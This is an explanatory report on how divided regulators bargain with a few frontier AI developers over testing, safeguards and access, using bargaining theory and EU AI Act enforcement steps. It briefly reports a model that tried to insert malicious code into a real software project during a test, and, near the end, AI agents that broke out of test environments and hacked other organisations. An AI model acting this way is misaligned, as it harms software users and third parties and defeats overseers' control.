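# How divided regulators bargain with a few frontier AI developers over deployment terms

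## The parties, their powers and what they bargain over

In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access to Anthropic's AI model Mythos 5. The American company offers it only to selected organisations because the model is good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Other organisations had been using it for three months by then, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), and Anthropic had previewed an earlier version to a small selected group in April.

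Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Since 2023, governments have been trying to attach conditions, called deployment terms, to the release of these models. The terms cover which tests come first, which safeguards stay switched on, and who may use the model, in which countries and from what date. A regulator here means any public body that sets, enforces or negotiates these terms, including the European Commission, the White House, national testing institutes, and American state legislatures and attorneys general. No single regulator sets all the terms, and regulators seldom negotiate together. Much of what they get depends on the developer's consent, and therefore on what each side could do without a deal.

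### Few developers, acting separately

By May 2026, five companies had agreed to let the US government test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The number of signatories is a cruder measure than market share, and it leaves out Meta and the Chinese laboratories, but it shows roughly how few developers are involved. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research centre with support or input from Amazon and Microsoft among others, likewise places frontier models with a few mostly American firms, though it finds the wider AI industry more fragmented. Europe's main contender is Mistral, a French company valued at €21 billion, whose models ENISA is also testing, according to ECO's *União Europeia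 testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). But The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that no European company was at the frontier in the spring.

Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* put open Chinese models less than twelve months behind the frontier. If that is right, an agreement with the leading five developers on how to release a dangerous capability would control access for perhaps a year before anyone could download something comparable.

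Frontier AI is a concentrated industry, with few firms, but ENISA's experience suggests that these firms were not coordinated, at least on access. Coordinated firms act together, for instance by all refusing the same condition. In May OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no talk of access that the Commission was ready to discuss, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If the two companies had taken a common position, the Commission would have had no cooperative firm to point to. Instead, its spokesman could describe OpenAI's offer as the ideal outcome for the talks with Anthropic as well.

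CERRE argues that a state can monitor firms more easily when there are fewer of them, but that each firm's power is then closer to the state's, and the state is more vulnerable to capture. Capture means that officials end up serving the companies they oversee.

### The regulators and their powers

The European Commission has the broadest powers written specifically for these models. Since 2 August 2026, Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act have allowed its AI Office to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

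The United States has taken a milder approach. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the federal government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The same section disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in the same month the government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and a sister model, Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to suspend access. Any account of American powers therefore has to distinguish the testing institute, which relies on consent, from the rest of the federal government.

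| Regulator | What it can compel | What it can only request |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission and its AI Office | Documents, access for evaluations and corrective measures for general-purpose models, with fines behind them | Tests before a model is on the EU market; access for other EU bodies such as ENISA |
| EU member-state authorities | Compliance of most AI products sold on their territory | Action on a general-purpose model itself, which the AI Act reserves to the Commission |
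| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; it has no statutory powers over developers | Pre-release testing access, and cooperation after incidents |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Nothing; it works through voluntary agreements | Unreleased models, including versions without safeguards |
| Rest of the US federal government | Suspension of access to a model, through export controls | Up to 30 days' early access under Executive Order 14409 |
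| US states | Published safety plans and incident reports, under statutes such as those of California and New York | Pre-release testing access, and anything else their statutes omit |
| Middle powers such as Canada and Australia | Compliance with general privacy, consumer and online-safety law in services offered to their residents | Model access, tests and safeguards specific to frontier models |

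Bodies with nothing in the middle column have still gained access to models. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that CAISI, a NIST unit, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that its staff could see the models' full capability. Britain's institute tested Mythos in the spring, when the EU could not, despite having a statute.

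A developer's consent can lapse, though. ENISA did not receive the next version, Mythos 5.1. Neither did the British institute, according to one unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same weakness in the American order, whose scheme has a gap if a major developer declines to take part.

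Regulators may also lack the staff and money to use their powers. The Next Web reports that the AI Office began enforcement with 36 people. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has had no permanent head for months, and has stopped publishing its research. NIST does list new guidance from the centre on handling incidents, so the centre has probably stopped publishing only its findings on particular models. A body with so few resources needs developers' engineers to spend time with it and explain what it is looking at, in addition to needing the developers' permission.

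The authorities also have different purposes. The US government recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST's CAISSI page lists among its duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The institute therefore tests American developers and also defends them against such regulation abroad. The EU has smaller divisions of its own. When OpenAI made its offer in May, the Commission had not decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or its digital department, DG Connect, would receive the model. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers' offices. CERRE groups Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and others as middle powers, which deal with mostly foreign-owned companies and tend to prefer multilateral agreement and soft law, meaning guidance without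 legal force.

Secrecy divides regulators further, because a regulator in Ottawa or Sacramento can hardly ask for the terms Washington got without knowing what they are. Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified standard to decide which models count as "covered". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency both sets the test and judges the result, and that nobody has published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

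### What each side wants

Regulators ask developers for some or all of the following.

- Tests, ideally before release and on the version that users will get. The version is a real sticking point: neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is examining, The Next Web notes.
- Safeguards, such as refusals of dangerous requests, and limits on who may use a model at all.
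- Incident reports. In a July test Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project, and Anthropic and the British institute published a joint review of the episode in October, which Kumari summarises.
- Delay, so that defenders can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. The 30-day window in the American order serves this purpose.
- Model access for the defenders themselves. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Mythos to more than forty organisations, mainly American, to find and fix flaws.
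- Compute, the processing capacity that advanced models run on. Anthropic attached up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026). Governments also want data centres on their own soil.

Developers have their own list.

- Markets, above all permission to sell in a large one without interruption.
- Legal certainty. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs it gets a recognised way of showing that it meets its duties under the AI Act.
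- Contracts. Governments are large customers, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs American agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff.
- Chips, power and sites, which depend on export licences, grid connections and building permits.

Some items do not fit neatly into either list. When Anthropic offered ENISA access at the end of May, what access to EU systems the company would receive in return was an open and sensitive question, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). The Congressional Research Service expects developers that take part in testing to gain closer security cooperation with federal agencies but also, along with it, to face more probing questions about model design and training data.

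The agency that wants something from a developer rarely controls what the developer wants in return. ENISA wants access to a model but cannot grant building permits, and CAISI wants early versions but cannot award a Pentagon contract. Comparing countries does not reveal this kind of division, because a government may have plenty that a developer wants and still be represented in negotiations by an agency that controls none of it.

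### Leverage, surplus and information rent

Four terms from bargaining theory describe what happens when such parties meet, and can be explained with the sale of a used van. A woman wants to sell her van to a neighbour. A dealer would pay her €3,000 for it, and the neighbour could buy a similar one from a garage for €4,000.

Those alternatives are their disagreement payoffs, what each gets if the negotiation fails. She sells to the dealer for €3,000, and he buys another van for €4,000. Any price in between leaves both better off. The €1,000 gap is the surplus, the amount they gain together by agreeing. If they split it evenly, he pays €3,500.

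Now the dealer closes, and her only other offer is €2,000 from a scrapyard. At the old price of €3,500, she would lose €1,500 if the talks failed, and he would lose €500. He has leverage because she would lose more, so he can get better terms without needing to threaten anything. An even split of the new, larger surplus puts the price at €3,000, which leaves her €500 worse off than before even though there is more to gain from a deal.

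Finally, suppose the dealer is back, but she does not know what the garage charges and guesses €3,400. She accepts €3,200, which she thinks splits the difference. The neighbour keeps €300 that he would have paid if she had known the garage's price, and this gain is called an information rent. In AI negotiations it usually goes to the developer, which knows far better than the regulator what another month of testing or a stricter safeguard would cost it.

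In the spring of 2026 ENISA was in roughly the same position as the van seller after the dealer closes. Without a deal it had no access to Mythos, while Anthropic went on serving its chosen partners. But unlike the seller, who can keep her van and be no worse off than she was that morning, a regulator that walks away from a powerful hacking tool still faces the danger, because European networks stay exposed whether or not ENISA has studied the tool. Disagreement payoffs can also shift during the talks. The Commission's powers became enforceable on 2 August, between Anthropic's offer and the handover, and the company had reason to care about relations with an authority that could soon demand documents. It is not known whether this influenced Anthropic. The Commission has not said, and American export controls complicated the negotiations in the meantime.

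### Where rule-making turns into bargaining

In ordinary rule-making, an authority sets a rule that binds the company without its consent. Bargaining begins when each side needs something the other can withhold. A voluntary testing agreement depends entirely on bargaining, because there is no agreement unless the developer signs. Statutes bind companies without their consent, but companies and officials still bargain over them at three stages.

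The first is drafting, as the American order instructs agencies to design the voluntary framework with the developers it will cover. In Europe, the Commission has agreed to cut back parts of the AI Act, citing competitiveness, while the US government increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue.

The parties also bargain over interpretation, because a legal duty to assess risk doesn't specify what a proper assessment looks like. Martino Lena argues that the Code of Practice names the stages at which a developer must disclose information but leaves it considerable room to decide what is relevant. In her example, GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous request in a capability test, and OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. That was a cautious choice, but it was the company's to make, and a rival could choose differently and report a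 lower risk from the same behaviour.

An office of 36 people cannot evaluate every model in depth, so it must choose its enforcement cases, and it will be tempted to accept a quick promise from a developer rather than enter a long dispute. The developer knows this and may offer cooperation that saves the office work, or supply the legal minimum and wait. ENISA's tests will make the question of enforcement more pressing, since it remains unclear what would happen if they found a serious problem in either model.

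## How a bargain is divided, and when separate regulators get less

The neighbours in the van example split the surplus evenly. The standard argument for an even split comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which the American mathematician John Nash considered how much two rational people should each expect to get when both can gain from cooperating. He put three conditions on the answer. The two never settle for one outcome if another would leave both better off. If their positions are identical, they gain the same amount. And if some options they would not have chosen disappear, their choice stays the same. Nash proved that only one rule meets these conditions, which is to choose the outcome that maximizes the product of the two gains. The product is high when the gains are balanced. For example, gains of 5 and 5 multiply to 25, while gains of 9 and 1 multiply to 9.

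### One regulator and one developer

Suppose that selling a model in a country is worth v to the developer, and that having the model there is worth b to the regulator, perhaps because banks and hospitals could use it to find flaws in their software. The developer accepts conditions that cost it t, such as tests, delay or safeguards. For now, assume that the conditions are worth exactly as much to the regulator as they cost the developer, and that both sides get 0 if the talks fail. The developer then gains v − t from a deal and the regulator gains b + t. Under Nash's rule they choose the t that maximises

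(v − t)(b + t)

The two gains always add up to v + b, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Setting v − t equal to b + t gives

t = (v − b) / 2

If the market is worth 10 to the developer, the results are as follows.

| Value of the model to the regulator (b) | Conditions it obtains (t) | Each side's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 14 | −2 | 12 |

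A regulator with no use for the model gets conditions that cost the developer half of what the market is worth. One that values the model at 6 gets much less. When the regulator needs the model more than the developer needs the market, t is negative and the regulator makes the concessions. It might waive a requirement, offer public computing capacity or open its systems to the developer. Giving Anthropic access to EU systems in return for Mythos would have been such a concession.

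The regulator with b = 14 still gains more than the one with b = 0 (12 instead of 5), but all of its gain comes from having the model. A digital ministry that wanted the technology could be pleased with such a deal, while a safety agency in the same government that wanted tests and safeguards would get neither.

### Alternatives and patience

Disagreement payoffs are rarely zero. If the developer gets D without a deal and the regulator gets R, the same calculation gives

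t = (v − b − D + R) / 2

so half of any improvement in a party's position without a deal ends up in the terms. Take the case of v = 10 and b = 6, where t was 2. If a failure of the talks would leave the country's networks exposed to attackers, at a cost of 4, R is −4 and the regulator gets no conditions at all. The result is the same if the regulator loses nothing but the developer could earn 4 by giving the same chips and staff to other customers. If instead the regulator already had a rival's model worth 4 to it, t would rise to 4.

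The formula treats every alternative as something a party has once the talks fail, as in the van example. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) criticised this treatment as naive. It argued that an alternative available only by leaving the talks affects the deal only if the party would really leave. Suppose b is 0 again, so the regulator gets 5, but it could leave for a deal with another developer worth 4. The formula would raise t to 7. But a regulator that can have 5 by staying will not leave for 4, so the developer can ignore the possibility and t stays at 5. If the other deal were worth 7, the developer would have to match it, and t would rise only to 7. The paper's experiment supported this prediction over the conventional one.

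European staff could have used OpenAI's cyber model while the Commission negotiated for Anthropic's, so OpenAI's offer probably improved the Commission's position even if nobody in Brussels saw its model as a full replacement.

The split also depends on time. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) replaced Nash's conditions with an explicit sequence of offers. One party proposes a split of the surplus, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counteroffer a round later. Each party's patience is a number between 0 and 1, equal to what one unit received a round later is worth to that party today. Let p be the patience of the party that proposes first and q that of the other.

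Whoever proposes has to offer just enough that the other gains nothing by waiting. If the first party keeps x when it proposes, and the second would keep y when its turn came, then x = 1 − qy and, by the same reasoning, y = 1 − px. Solving the two equations gives the first party's share:

x = (1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose a round lasts a month, the developer's patience is 0.95 and the regulator's is 0.90. The developer gets 69% of the surplus if it proposes first and about 66% if the regulator does. On a surplus of 10, the regulator gets conditions worth between 3.1 and 3.4, where Nash's rule gave it 5, only because it is somewhat less patient. When both have a patience of 0.90, the first to propose gets 53%. This small advantage disappears as delay becomes less important, and *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that the outcome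 then approaches Nash's.

The exact size of the effect isn't reliable, because it depends on how the model treats delay. In another version that Rubinstein considered, each party pays a fixed cost for every round of talks, and the party with the lower cost gets everything if it proposes first, however small the difference. But the direction of the effect is the same in both versions, which helps explain why the same regulator can be strong in one negotiation and weak in another. A developer waiting for permission to launch is in a hurry, since its model loses value as rivals release better ones. Anthropic was in no such hurry over ENISA, because it already had its chosen partners.

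### Two regulators, apart or together

Suppose two jurisdictions of equal size face the same developer. Before any conditions, the developer gains V(1) from serving one of them and V(2) from serving both. For simplicity, set b to 0.

If the regulators negotiate separately and at the same time, each expects the other to reach a deal. Each negotiation is therefore only over the extra V(2) − V(1), because the developer will have V(1) even if the talks fail, and each regulator gets half of that extra value. If the two regulators negotiate as one, the developer loses all of V(2) if the talks fail, and the joint regulator gets half of V(2).

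Whether regulators get more by bargaining separately or jointly depends on why the developer wants the markets. Suppose it has enough chips to serve 100 customers, who pay 1 each, and each of two jurisdictions has 80 customers waiting. Either jurisdiction alone is worth 80 to the developer, but both together are worth only 100, because the chips run out. If one regulator refuses, the developer loses only 20, since it can still serve 80 customers in the other jurisdiction. If each bargain splits the gain equally, each regulator gets 10, for a total of 20, while a joint regulator would get 50.

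Suppose instead that chips are plentiful, but the developer must first spend 40 on preparing the model for release, after which each jurisdiction brings in 70. One market alone is worth 30 and both are worth 100. Either regulator can deprive the developer of 70 by refusing, so each gets 35. Together the separate regulators get 70, while a joint regulator would still get 50.

| | V(1) | V(2) | Each separate regulator | Separate total | Joint regulator |
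|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | 80 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Balance point | 50 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Shared launch cost | 30 | 100 | 35 | 70 | 50 |

Regulators therefore have less leverage separately than together when the second market adds less than the first, and more when it adds more. In the shared-cost case, each regulator can claim half of the same 40, because the launch would barely be profitable with only one of their markets.

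The figure of 70 is slightly too high. If one regulator refused, the developer would be left with a market worth 30 and a promise to the other regulator that costs it 35, so it would rather cancel the launch. Each regulator can therefore stop the entire launch, and it bargains over whatever the other leaves. If each splits that amount evenly with the developer, each gets a third of 100. Their total is 67, which is still more than 50. Adilov and Alexander (2002), in *Asymmetric Bargaining Power and Pivotal Buyers*, a staff paper of the US Federal Communications Commission, call a buyer "pivotal" if the seller could not cover its costs without it. Ten equally pivotal regulators would leave the developer 9 of its 100, and a company expecting that might not prepare the launch at all.

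The comparison also holds when the regulators want the model. If each values it at 30, two separate regulators in the scarce-chip case now concede 5 each for access, or 10 in total, while a joint regulator obtains conditions worth 20. The gap is still 30.

### The general result and the evidence for it

Economists worked this out for unions and shops long before anyone applied it to AI. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models a firm that must reach agreement with two groups of workers. The groups form a joint union if either can replace the other in production, and separate unions if the firm needs both. The model above is the same, with a developer in place of the firm and regulators in place of the workers.

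Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role of Firm Size in Bilateral Bargaining*, extended the idea to one supplier and any number of buyers. Merging helps the buyers if the supplier's surplus is concave, meaning that each extra sale adds less than the one before, and hurts them if it is convex, meaning that each extra sale adds more. Inderst and Wey (2003), in *Bargaining, Mergers, and Technology Choice in Bilaterally Oligopolistic Industries*, allowed for several suppliers as well and found that buyers gain from merging when the suppliers' unit costs rise with output and lose when unit costs fall.

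Chipty and Snyder then measured the curve in American cable television, where channels sell programmes to cable operators and also earn money from advertising. Using several years of advertising revenue, they estimated that the channels' surplus was convex. In their model, an operator that bought another weakened its bargaining position with the channels, so they concluded that operators merged to become more efficient rather than to bargain better.

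Later work on the same industry suggests that this account is incomplete. Doudchenko and Yurukoglu (2016), in *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry*, estimated that large distributors such as Comcast pay about 25% less for content than smaller ones. The two findings are compatible if large buyers have some other advantage that outweighs the effect of the curve's shape. Markets may also have changed between the two studies.

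*Do Buyer-Size Discounts Depend on the Curvature of the Surplus Function?* (Normann, Ruffle and Snyder, 2003) reports a laboratory experiment that isolates the effect of the curve. In it, 72 people traded a fictitious good for real money. Each market had one seller, two small buyers who wanted one unit each, and a large buyer who wanted two. Only the seller's costs differed between the three versions. When each additional unit cost more to produce, large buyers bid 12% less per unit than small ones, and sellers were also more willing to accept low bids from them. When unit costs were constant or falling, large and small buyers bid practically the same.

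This is good evidence that size alone does not bring a discount. It is weaker evidence of how big the discount is, since in theory the large buyer should have paid 37.5 per unit and a small one 60, a much bigger gap than the experiment found. The experiment also did not show large buyers paying more when unit costs fell, a case where the theory allows several outcomes, including a large-buyer discount. So the claim that division hurts regulators in the scarce-chip case has more experimental support than the claim that it helps them in the shared-cost case.

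### Which case fits frontier AI

None of these works is about AI, and what follows is inference from how developers earn and spend money.

Scarce computing capacity points to the first case. A developer that cannot meet all its demand loses little when one market closes, because the chips that served users in Paris can serve users in Chicago or Tokyo instead. Likewise, engineers who would have helped ENISA test a model can help another institute or customer. The developer loses even less with a restricted model, because it has chosen to serve only a limited number of organisations and can fill the places elsewhere.

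Costs that the developer could still avoid have the opposite effect. Training a model is expensive, and the same model serves every market, so each large market that refuses makes the next training run harder to justify. Network effects work in the same direction, because they make a product worth more to each user as more people use it. An international bank, for example, may want one AI system for all its offices and lose interest if half of them can't have it. Keeping several versions also adds costs, so a developer would prefer to build, test and maintain one product for all markets, and a single regulator that insists on something different can prevent that.

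In many negotiations, timing probably determines which of the two cases applies. Suppose the developer in the shared-cost example has already spent the 40. One market is then worth 70 and both are worth 140, so the regulators get 35 each whether they negotiate jointly or separately, and negotiating separately could matter only if chips were short. Talks about a finished model such as Mythos 5 are like this, so regulators that sought access to it one by one were probably at a disadvantage. When rules cover models that nobody has trained yet, the developer can still decide how much to spend and on which markets, so separate regulators may have more leverage than they seem to. It is hard to say how much more, because the developers don't publish what each market is worth to them.

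Whether two regulators get less by bargaining separately also depends on which other markets the developer serves. Ide (2024), in *Revisting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes*, shows that two suppliers whose products reinforce each other can become substitutes for a shop once it also stocks a third product. The same can happen with countries. Suppose that preparing a launch costs 10, that the developer's chips can earn at most 100, and that Canada and Australia would bring in 30 each. If they were the only markets, the launch would be worth 20 with one of them and 50 with both. They would get 30 in total by bargaining separately and 25 by bargaining jointly. If there is also an American market worth 60, it covers the cost of the launch and takes up most of the chips, so the second of the two smaller countries adds only 10. Canada and Australia then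 get 10 in total by bargaining separately and 20 by bargaining jointly. Middle powers could therefore gain from bargaining jointly because the developer already has a large home market.

Ide offers this mechanism to explain a puzzle in American health care. Hospitals in different places bargain with the same insurers but don't compete for patients. Even so, studies Ide cites found prices 7 to 9% higher after such hospitals merged, and 17% higher in one case. Other economists attribute the rise to merged hospitals bargaining better. Ide also cites a 1998 merger of two hospitals in North Carolina, after which two insurers paid substantially more, one paid the same and one paid less. He treats this as only suggestive, because little is known about the insurers. If the same pattern holds for regulators, a bloc of them could get better terms from one developer and worse terms from another.

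### Testing the assumptions

Nash assumed equal bargaining skill, which is doubtful when the small AI Office faces a company with far more lawyers and engineers. Suppose each separate regulator gets only 30% of what is at stake. In the shared-cost case, the two together then get 42 instead of 70, while a joint body skilled enough to secure an even split would get 50. Adilov and Alexander show more generally that if skill grows with size, merging may help buyers even when the supplier's surplus is convex. In their worked example, the buyer who values the good most pays 16, while two less skilled buyers pay 28 and 36. They suggest that a merged buyer may know more about the terms others have received, keep the better of two negotiating teams, fear risk less and be more patient.

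The first two reasons apply well to regulators, given the secrecy around their deals. The argument from patience is less certain to apply. A bloc that has to consult all its members before answering an offer is slow, which is a disadvantage when they need the model soon. Adilov and Alexander also assume, rather than show, that skill grows with size.

Unequal bargaining skill can also make a joint body harder to hold together. In *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, Upmann and Müller (2014) allow the surplus to be divided unevenly and find that at least one of two groups of workers always does better with its own union. They call the joint union "a rather unstable institution". Similarly, a regulator whose market or testing institute gives it an unusually strong position could be tempted to leave a bloc, even if the bloc raises the total for everyone.

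Conditions are often worth more to the regulator than they cost the developer, so assuming that the two are equal is often too pessimistic. A week of outside testing, for example, may cost a company little and tell the regulator a lot. If each unit of cost to the developer is worth 3 to the regulator, the solution becomes t = (v − b/3) / 2. The regulator with b = 14, which had to concede 2 before, now obtains conditions that cost the developer about 2.7. Regulators that badly need a model can therefore still get something if they ask for conditions that cost the developer little. Nash limited the equal division of money profits to parties that share a medium of exchange, and regulators and developers mostly barter.

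The form of payment can also matter. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger*, studied two competing firms that each bargain with a supplier over inputs. Milliou and Petrakis (2005), in *Upstream Horizontal Mergers, Bargaining, Vertical Contracts*, revisited this setting and found that suppliers prefer to stay separate when they negotiate a fixed fee along with a unit price, even if they would have merged to negotiate the unit price alone. A one-off test before release resembles a fixed fee, and a safeguard that slows every query resembles a unit price. Regulators may therefore have different reasons to bargain jointly over tests than over safeguards.

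Talks seldom run at the same time, either. Suppose one regulator settles first and the other knows it. The second still bargains over V(2) − V(1). The first does better than before in the scarce-chip case, because if its talks failed, the developer would face the second regulator with no other market to rely on. Inderst and Wey's procedure leads to a third division, the Shapley value, in which each party gets the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could come together. The three methods give the following totals for the two examples.

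| How the regulators negotiate | Total with scarce chips | Total with a shared launch cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, at the same time | 20 | 70 |
| Separately, one after the other | 35 | 60 |
| Separately, by the Shapley value | 40 | 57 |
| Jointly | 50 | 50 |

The direction is the same in every row, but the amounts at stake are smaller than simultaneous talks suggest. The order in which the regulators settle also affects their shares. With scarce chips, the first to settle gets 25 and the second gets 10. With a shared launch cost, the first still gets 25 but the second gets 35, so each has a reason to let the other settle first. A developer that can choose the order, or make an attractive offer to one regulator alone, has more ways to exploit the division between them.

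Even in the shared-cost case, regulators might combine for a reason other than bargaining power. The 2001 working version of Inderst and Wey's paper, *Bargaining, mergers, and technology*, describes retailers that merge even though merging weakens their bargaining position, because suppliers then choose more efficient technology and everyone gains. A joint regulator could similarly give developers a stronger reason to lower the cost of complying in each additional market.

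A safeguard built into a model protects people wherever they use it, but each regulator so far has counted only the benefit to its own territory. Suppose a safeguard makes the developer worse off by 12 and is worth 8 to each of two regulators. Neither would give up other terms worth 12 to get it, so separate talks leave it out. A joint regulator would value it at 16 and ask for it. This argument for acting together doesn't depend on chips or launch costs, and it is strongest for protections against the dangers that cross borders most easily, such as attacks on software that every country uses. Separate regulators can recover part of the loss by sharing test results. If one institute tests a model and shares its findings, the others need their own access less, so by the formula above they can hold out for better terms.

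Nash's 1950 solution also applies only where neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. This is rarely true of AI. A developer that releases a hacking tool in one country changes the risks in all the others, and a government can fine a company or block its exports without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the theory to cases where the parties can threaten each other. Their choices then partly determine the disagreement payoffs, and a party can get better terms by threatening to make a failure to agree worse for the other side, provided the other side believes the threat would be carried out.

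## Threats to exclude a developer and threats to withdraw from a market

A regulator can threaten to keep a developer out of its market, and a developer can threaten to leave. Either way, the country would lose the model and the developer would lose its customers there. The other side will therefore believe a threat only if the party making it seems willing to accept its own loss.

### When exclusion is a believable threat

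Suppose again that a market is worth 10 to the developer. The regulator demands safeguards that would cost it 3, and threatens to block the model if it refuses. A developer that believed the threat would comply, because a gain of 7 is better than nothing. But to decide whether to believe it, the developer will first consider how much a block would hurt the regulator's own public.

Suppose a regulator threatens to block a model unless its developer adds safeguards. The model is worth 6 a year to people and businesses in the country, and would do harm worth 4 without the safeguards. The country is then 2 better off with the unsafe model than with no model. Blocking the model would hurt the people the regulator is supposed to protect, so the developer can refuse and expect the regulator to back down. If the harm were 8, the country would be 2 better off without the model, and the developer should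 believe the threat. The market's value to the developer doesn't affect this comparison. It only limits how much the developer would concede to avoid a block it expects.

The public loses less when a regulator blocks a model if people can switch to another. If a chatbot provides 6 units of benefit and a rival's provides 5 of them, the country loses only 1 unit by blocking the first, and even modest harm justifies doing so. A threat to exclude one developer is therefore more believable than a threat to exclude all of them at once.

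Shorter blocks also cause smaller losses. In the first example, the country loses about 0.17 and the developer 0.83 from a month without the model. A regulator that will face the same few companies for years might accept the country's loss so that they believe its next threat. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can also gain by giving up their freedom to back down. A statute takes away that freedom if it requires an agency to act rather than leaving the decision to the agency.

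Exclusion does little against harm that comes from abroad. If attackers in other countries cause 7 of the 8 units of harm, a block at home prevents only 1, while the country loses 6. Keeping a hacking model such as Mythos out of Europe alone would not remove the danger, though Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in an interview reported in dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

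### The AI Act's steps towards exclusion

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it can take several milder steps before exclusion. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the law.

The first step is a request for information. Article 91, in the European Commission's published text, lets the Commission demand the documentation that developers must keep and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. The Commission has to state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

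If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Office may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access can include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't watch what the evaluators do.

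In the third step, under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer meet its legal duties, reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers safeguards during these talks, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases in which companies offer to change their behaviour and avoid a formal finding against them. The law thus provides for bargaining, with the possible withdrawal of the model as the disagreement payoff.

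Under Article 101, the Commission can back all three steps with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, withholding documents, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a requested measure. The developer first receives the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

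For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine is €900 million. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, that would be 15% of its annual EU sales. This is a serious cost, but probably not enough to make a profitable company leave. A threat to fine a developer is also more credible than a threat to exclude it, because Europeans keep access to the model while the developer pays.

The Commission can act faster in an emergency. The July regulation allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and the Commission must provisionally find that the developer has broken the law. A developer might challenge this power in court, because the two articles of the AI Act on which the regulation rests call for detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines,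 and neither mentions interim bans.

By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly confirmed using only the first step, the information requests. It was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The proceedings would concern AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg adds that the proceedings could increase tensions with the United States, another drawback of enforcement that a developer can take into account. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November a group of campaign organisations, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to support the full range of steps, up to removal from the market.

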